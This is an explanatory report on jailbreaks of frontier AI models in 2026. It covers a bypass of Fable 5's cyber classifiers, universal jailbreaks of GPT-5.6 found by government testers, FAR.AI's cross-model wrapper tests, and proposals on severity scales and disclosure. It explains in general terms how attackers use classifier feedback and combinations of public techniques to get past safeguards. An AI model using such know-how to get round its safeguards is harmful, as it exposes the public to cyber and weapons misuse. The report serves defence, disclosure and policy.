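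Anthropic called the bypass "narrow" and "non-universal", and later published tests to support this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

The White House disagreed about how seriously Anthropic had taken the report. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, as saying that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or remove the model. Sacks thought this was inconsistent with Anthropic's reputation as a safety company. He does not call the jailbreak universal in the quoted remarks.

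The available evidence therefore suggests that the bypass was not a universal jailbreak, but most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making the finding look minor. Anthropic says that the method exposed none of Fable's unique abilities, but its tests show only that other models could do the same work on the code in Amazon's report. An attacker might have been able to reuse the method on other software, where Fable could perhaps find flaws that weaker models would miss.

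### Why defensive and offensive requests look alike

The episode shows how hard it is to tell defensive cybersecurity work from preparation for an attack. Anthropic trains Fable's classifiers to sort cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block |
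| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

A request to check code for flaws is low-risk or benign if the code contains only simple flaws, but high-risk if it contains a flaw that no other model can find. Which category applies may be unknown until the model has checked the code. For much of the high-risk category, Anthropic says the deciding factor is who is doing the work and whether they have permission, which a classifier usually cannot tell from the text. Two people could therefore send the same code with the same request, and their requests could belong in different categories.

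A classifier can therefore misclassify such a request even without a wrapper. Anthropic addresses this with the wide "safety margin" described earlier, and in its view Amazon's method reached only into this margin.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this method, so it does not show how well the classifier would stop a new one. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, though Anthropic does not say how many more. If Anthropic is right that the method enabled only routine defensive work, the fix inconvenienced ordinary programmers while removing little danger.

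CyberScoop reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed with the Commerce Department to deploy the models with new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the department's AI testers examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Users regained access to Fable on 1 July, almost 19 days after losing it.

### Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published on 9 July, describes a clearer failure. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards in several rounds. OpenAI improved them after each round, but the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests every time. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The Institute often developed the jailbreaks within hours, and they did not seem to reduce the model's performance on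 public tests of offensive cyber skills.

The Institute had much better access than an ordinary attacker. It could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and it saw each classifier's verdict immediately. It could therefore learn why an attempt had failed. An ordinary attacker, who sees only that it failed, would probably need much longer, but the system card includes no estimate of how much longer.

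OpenAI's own automated search also found a universal jailbreak that left the model's abilities almost intact. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.6% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, a jailbreak tax of less than 1% by the earlier measure. With blocking turned on, the jailbroken model completed 10% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The zero is for this one attack, which the developers had already seen.

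Four private organisations also tested the system for over a month, with similar access to its internal workings. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. It had also worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the Institute reported, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, likewise says in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* (Kahn, 2026) that patching the reported attacks does not block the whole category.

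OpenAI's monitoring figures suggest that cyber requests are harder to classify than biological ones. On deliberately difficult test sets, the complete monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases, so its miss rate was nearly four times as high for cybersecurity. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the gap is consistent with many cyber requests looking the same whether they come from an attacker or a defender.

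Kahn reports that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks appeared at least as severe as the one that led to the controls on Fable 5. Judging by the two companies' accounts, they were certainly broader. However, the Institute used privileged access to find them before release, and OpenAI had worked on fixes by launch, whereas Amazon found the Fable 5 jailbreak when customers were already using the model. The comparison shows that such findings are treated inconsistently, but it does not show that GPT-5.6 was the more dangerous product at release.

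### Four companies' models under the same attacks

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison tested different companies' models with the same attacks. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random wrappers and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. Their 360 test requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. The table shows how many wrappers were universal in at least one domain.

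| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random wrappers | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen wrappers | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,200 |

The estimate for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone was $24. The two highest figures are the lower limits explained earlier, which apply only to an attacker who searches at random.

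Newer models were not always safer. Ten of the expert's wrappers were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar or larger number of universal jailbreaks. This again suggests that defences for one subject give little protection in others.

The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search also found. On Grok and Gemini, success rates for random and expert-chosen wrappers rose and fell together across domains (a rank correlation of 0.93). Developers can therefore use low-effort automated tests to find where a poorly defended model needs work, even if those tests understate how easily an expert would break it.

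FAR.AI argues that overall safety depends on the leading model with the weakest safeguards, because an attacker who fails against one company's model can try another's. This holds only if the less protected model can do what the attacker needs. Jailbreaking Grok would not help with a task that only Fable 5 could perform.

### Why a model can pass and still fall to experts

None of FAR.AI's 1,500 wrappers worked against GPT-5.6 Sol, although the Institute had found universal jailbreaks for it within hours. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in its tests, but the Institute found one in six hours.

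One reason is that FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, which did not change in response to the model's answers. Feedback can make an attack much easier. A combination lock with ten wheels of ten digits has 10 billion possible combinations, but if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, 100 tries are enough to open it. Real safeguards do not give such clear signals, but the Institute could see each classifier's verdict, which gave it far more information than FAR.AI's wrappers could use.

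Developers can also prepare for public techniques, for example by adding them to a classifier's training data. A new attack may use a weakness that no public technique exploits, and testing a thousand more combinations of known techniques might not reveal that weakness.

The tasks also differed. FAR.AI sent requests through a chat interface and scored the text of the answers. Some of the Institute's jailbreaks worked while the model acted as an agent over many steps, where safeguards have to judge a long series of actions that may each look harmless. FAR.AI's grader also missed about 11% of true successes in the cyber domain, too few to explain why it found no universal jailbreaks.

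The tests examined different versions of the safeguards. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 in the week of 13 July. By then, OpenAI had worked on blocking the attacks the Institute reported, and Fable 5 already had the classifier against Amazon's method. Neither result shows how the earlier versions would have done.

### The record in late 2026

By November, newer models had replaced some of those that FAR.AI tested. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons across 54 models. The rate for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which had a rate of 6.2% for biological weapons.

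Such rates look small, but attackers can retry. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would succeed at least once in:

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |

Real attempts are not independent, and a company that monitors accounts may stop the attacker long before the fiftieth attempt. The rates also do not show whether any attack is universal. An average of 1.4% could mean that one attack in 70 always works or that every attack works occasionally, and reuse would be much more dangerous in the first case.

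These figures count successful attempts, so they cannot be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts of reusable wrappers. They do show that companies' newest models still differed about fourfold on the same chemical test.

### Agreeing on how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about severity, and the AI industry had no common scale for measuring it. Software security has long had one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar rating system. It grades jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and their ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

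The scale in Anthropic's July draft, for example, has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, they rate it level 0, however broad it is.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would therefore rate 0. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks would presumably score high on breadth, since they worked across many cyber tasks, and low on ease of discovery, since the Institute kept them confidential. But the Institute expected testers to find similar ones, and a low discovery score could soon be outdated if an attacker found the same weakness independently.

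Measuring capability gain against existing tools has a similar problem. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because any scanner can find the flaw. That makes sense for an old flaw, but it is more troubling if the "existing tools" include another company's capable but poorly guarded model, because every such release would lower the rating of jailbreaks elsewhere without making anyone safer.

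### Reporting a jailbreak safely

A severity scale helps only if companies hear about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that outside researchers often have nowhere suitable to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

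OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants have to sign confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these agreements can prevent researchers from ever publishing a finding, and leave unclear whether researchers may tell other affected companies. This is a serious problem when a wrapper transfers between models, since several companies may need to fix the same weakness. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria that researchers cannot see, and have a reason to understate the severity of the findings.

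Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, but it does not pay for reports. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other companies about it, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the programme because of pressure over the export controls, and would like the same rules to apply to other kinds of misuse.

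They propose that companies limit confidentiality to the harmful details, publish their grading criteria and accept reports year-round. They also want an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, alert every affected company and government at the same time, and let the researcher publish after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process.

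A software flaw often has a definite repair, but blocking one wrapper may leave similar ones usable, so even a general description could help an attacker after the official fix. A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, making it an attractive target for thieves. These risks justify careful rules about what to publish and who has access, but they do not justify leaving researchers without a reply.

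### Common minimum standards

GovAI and FAR.AI have each proposed a common standard. GovAI's standard covers biological misuse, while FAR.AI's also covers other weapons and cyberattacks. FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum because it includes only attacks that developers can stop with defences already in use elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet FAR.AI's standard, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

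A minimum of this kind can identify a badly defended model with little effort, as it did with Grok and Gemini. It is much less informative about the best-defended models, since GPT-5.6 Sol passed. Developers could also train their classifiers on the published techniques until they pass, without becoming much better at stopping new ones. FAR.AI plans to update the attacks over time, which would help, but models that pass would still need testing by people who adapt their attacks to the defence.

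Anthropic has promised to give the US government early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It has also promised to report significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing. Early access lets officials find problems before customers depend on a model and judge a reported jailbreak against their own tests. These commitments are voluntary and cover only Anthropic, which also calls for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

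### Should a jailbreak take a model off the market?

The case for restricting a model depends on how much harm an attacker could do before a fix. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. A universal jailbreak of Fable could therefore have given any user abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. Officials who learn of a bypass may not know at first how far it extends, and attackers could do harm while officials wait to be certain.

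There is also a reason not to leave the decision to the developer, which loses money and reputation if it withdraws a product. Government pressure did produce results. Within three weeks, Anthropic had a new classifier and had promised closer cooperation.

Anthropic counters that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because no company can prevent every one. The Institute's record strongly supports the claim that no company can prevent them all. Every system it had tested by the end of 2025 had a universal jailbreak, so even a rule that banned models only for universal jailbreaks would have banned all of them. A workable rule therefore has to consider how severe a jailbreak is and whether the developer can fix it quickly.

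Withdrawal also harms legitimate users, including those who use the model to repair software. It does little to stop attackers if another available model can do the same work, and it may send users to products with weaker safeguards. A developer that expects a report to shut down its product may also become less willing to let outsiders test it. The export controls were particularly crude because they distinguished users by nationality, which is a poor indicator of whether someone intends to misuse a jailbreak.

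Much of the disagreement is about whether the jailbreak provides a dangerous ability that attackers cannot get elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widespread. A temporary restriction can also give defenders time if a jailbreak removes the safeguards from a model well ahead of its rivals. It achieves much less when older models can do the same thing, as Anthropic's tests found they could in the Fable case.

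Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected to the process, and wants a law with transparent rules and decisions based on technical evidence. An order that takes effect within hours and gives no details makes it hard for a developer to fix the problem or dispute the finding. A fair process could still allow emergency action if officials promptly share the evidence and state what would end the restriction.

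Delaying a model's release avoids withdrawing it from people who already depend on it. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The aim is for safety and security measures to keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model, which Amodei may extend if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

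*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing these steps, argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. The release pause applies that principle before customers have access, when a failed test is much less disruptive than a recall. But Anthropic will decide for itself when its filters are good enough, and its pause does not bind other companies.
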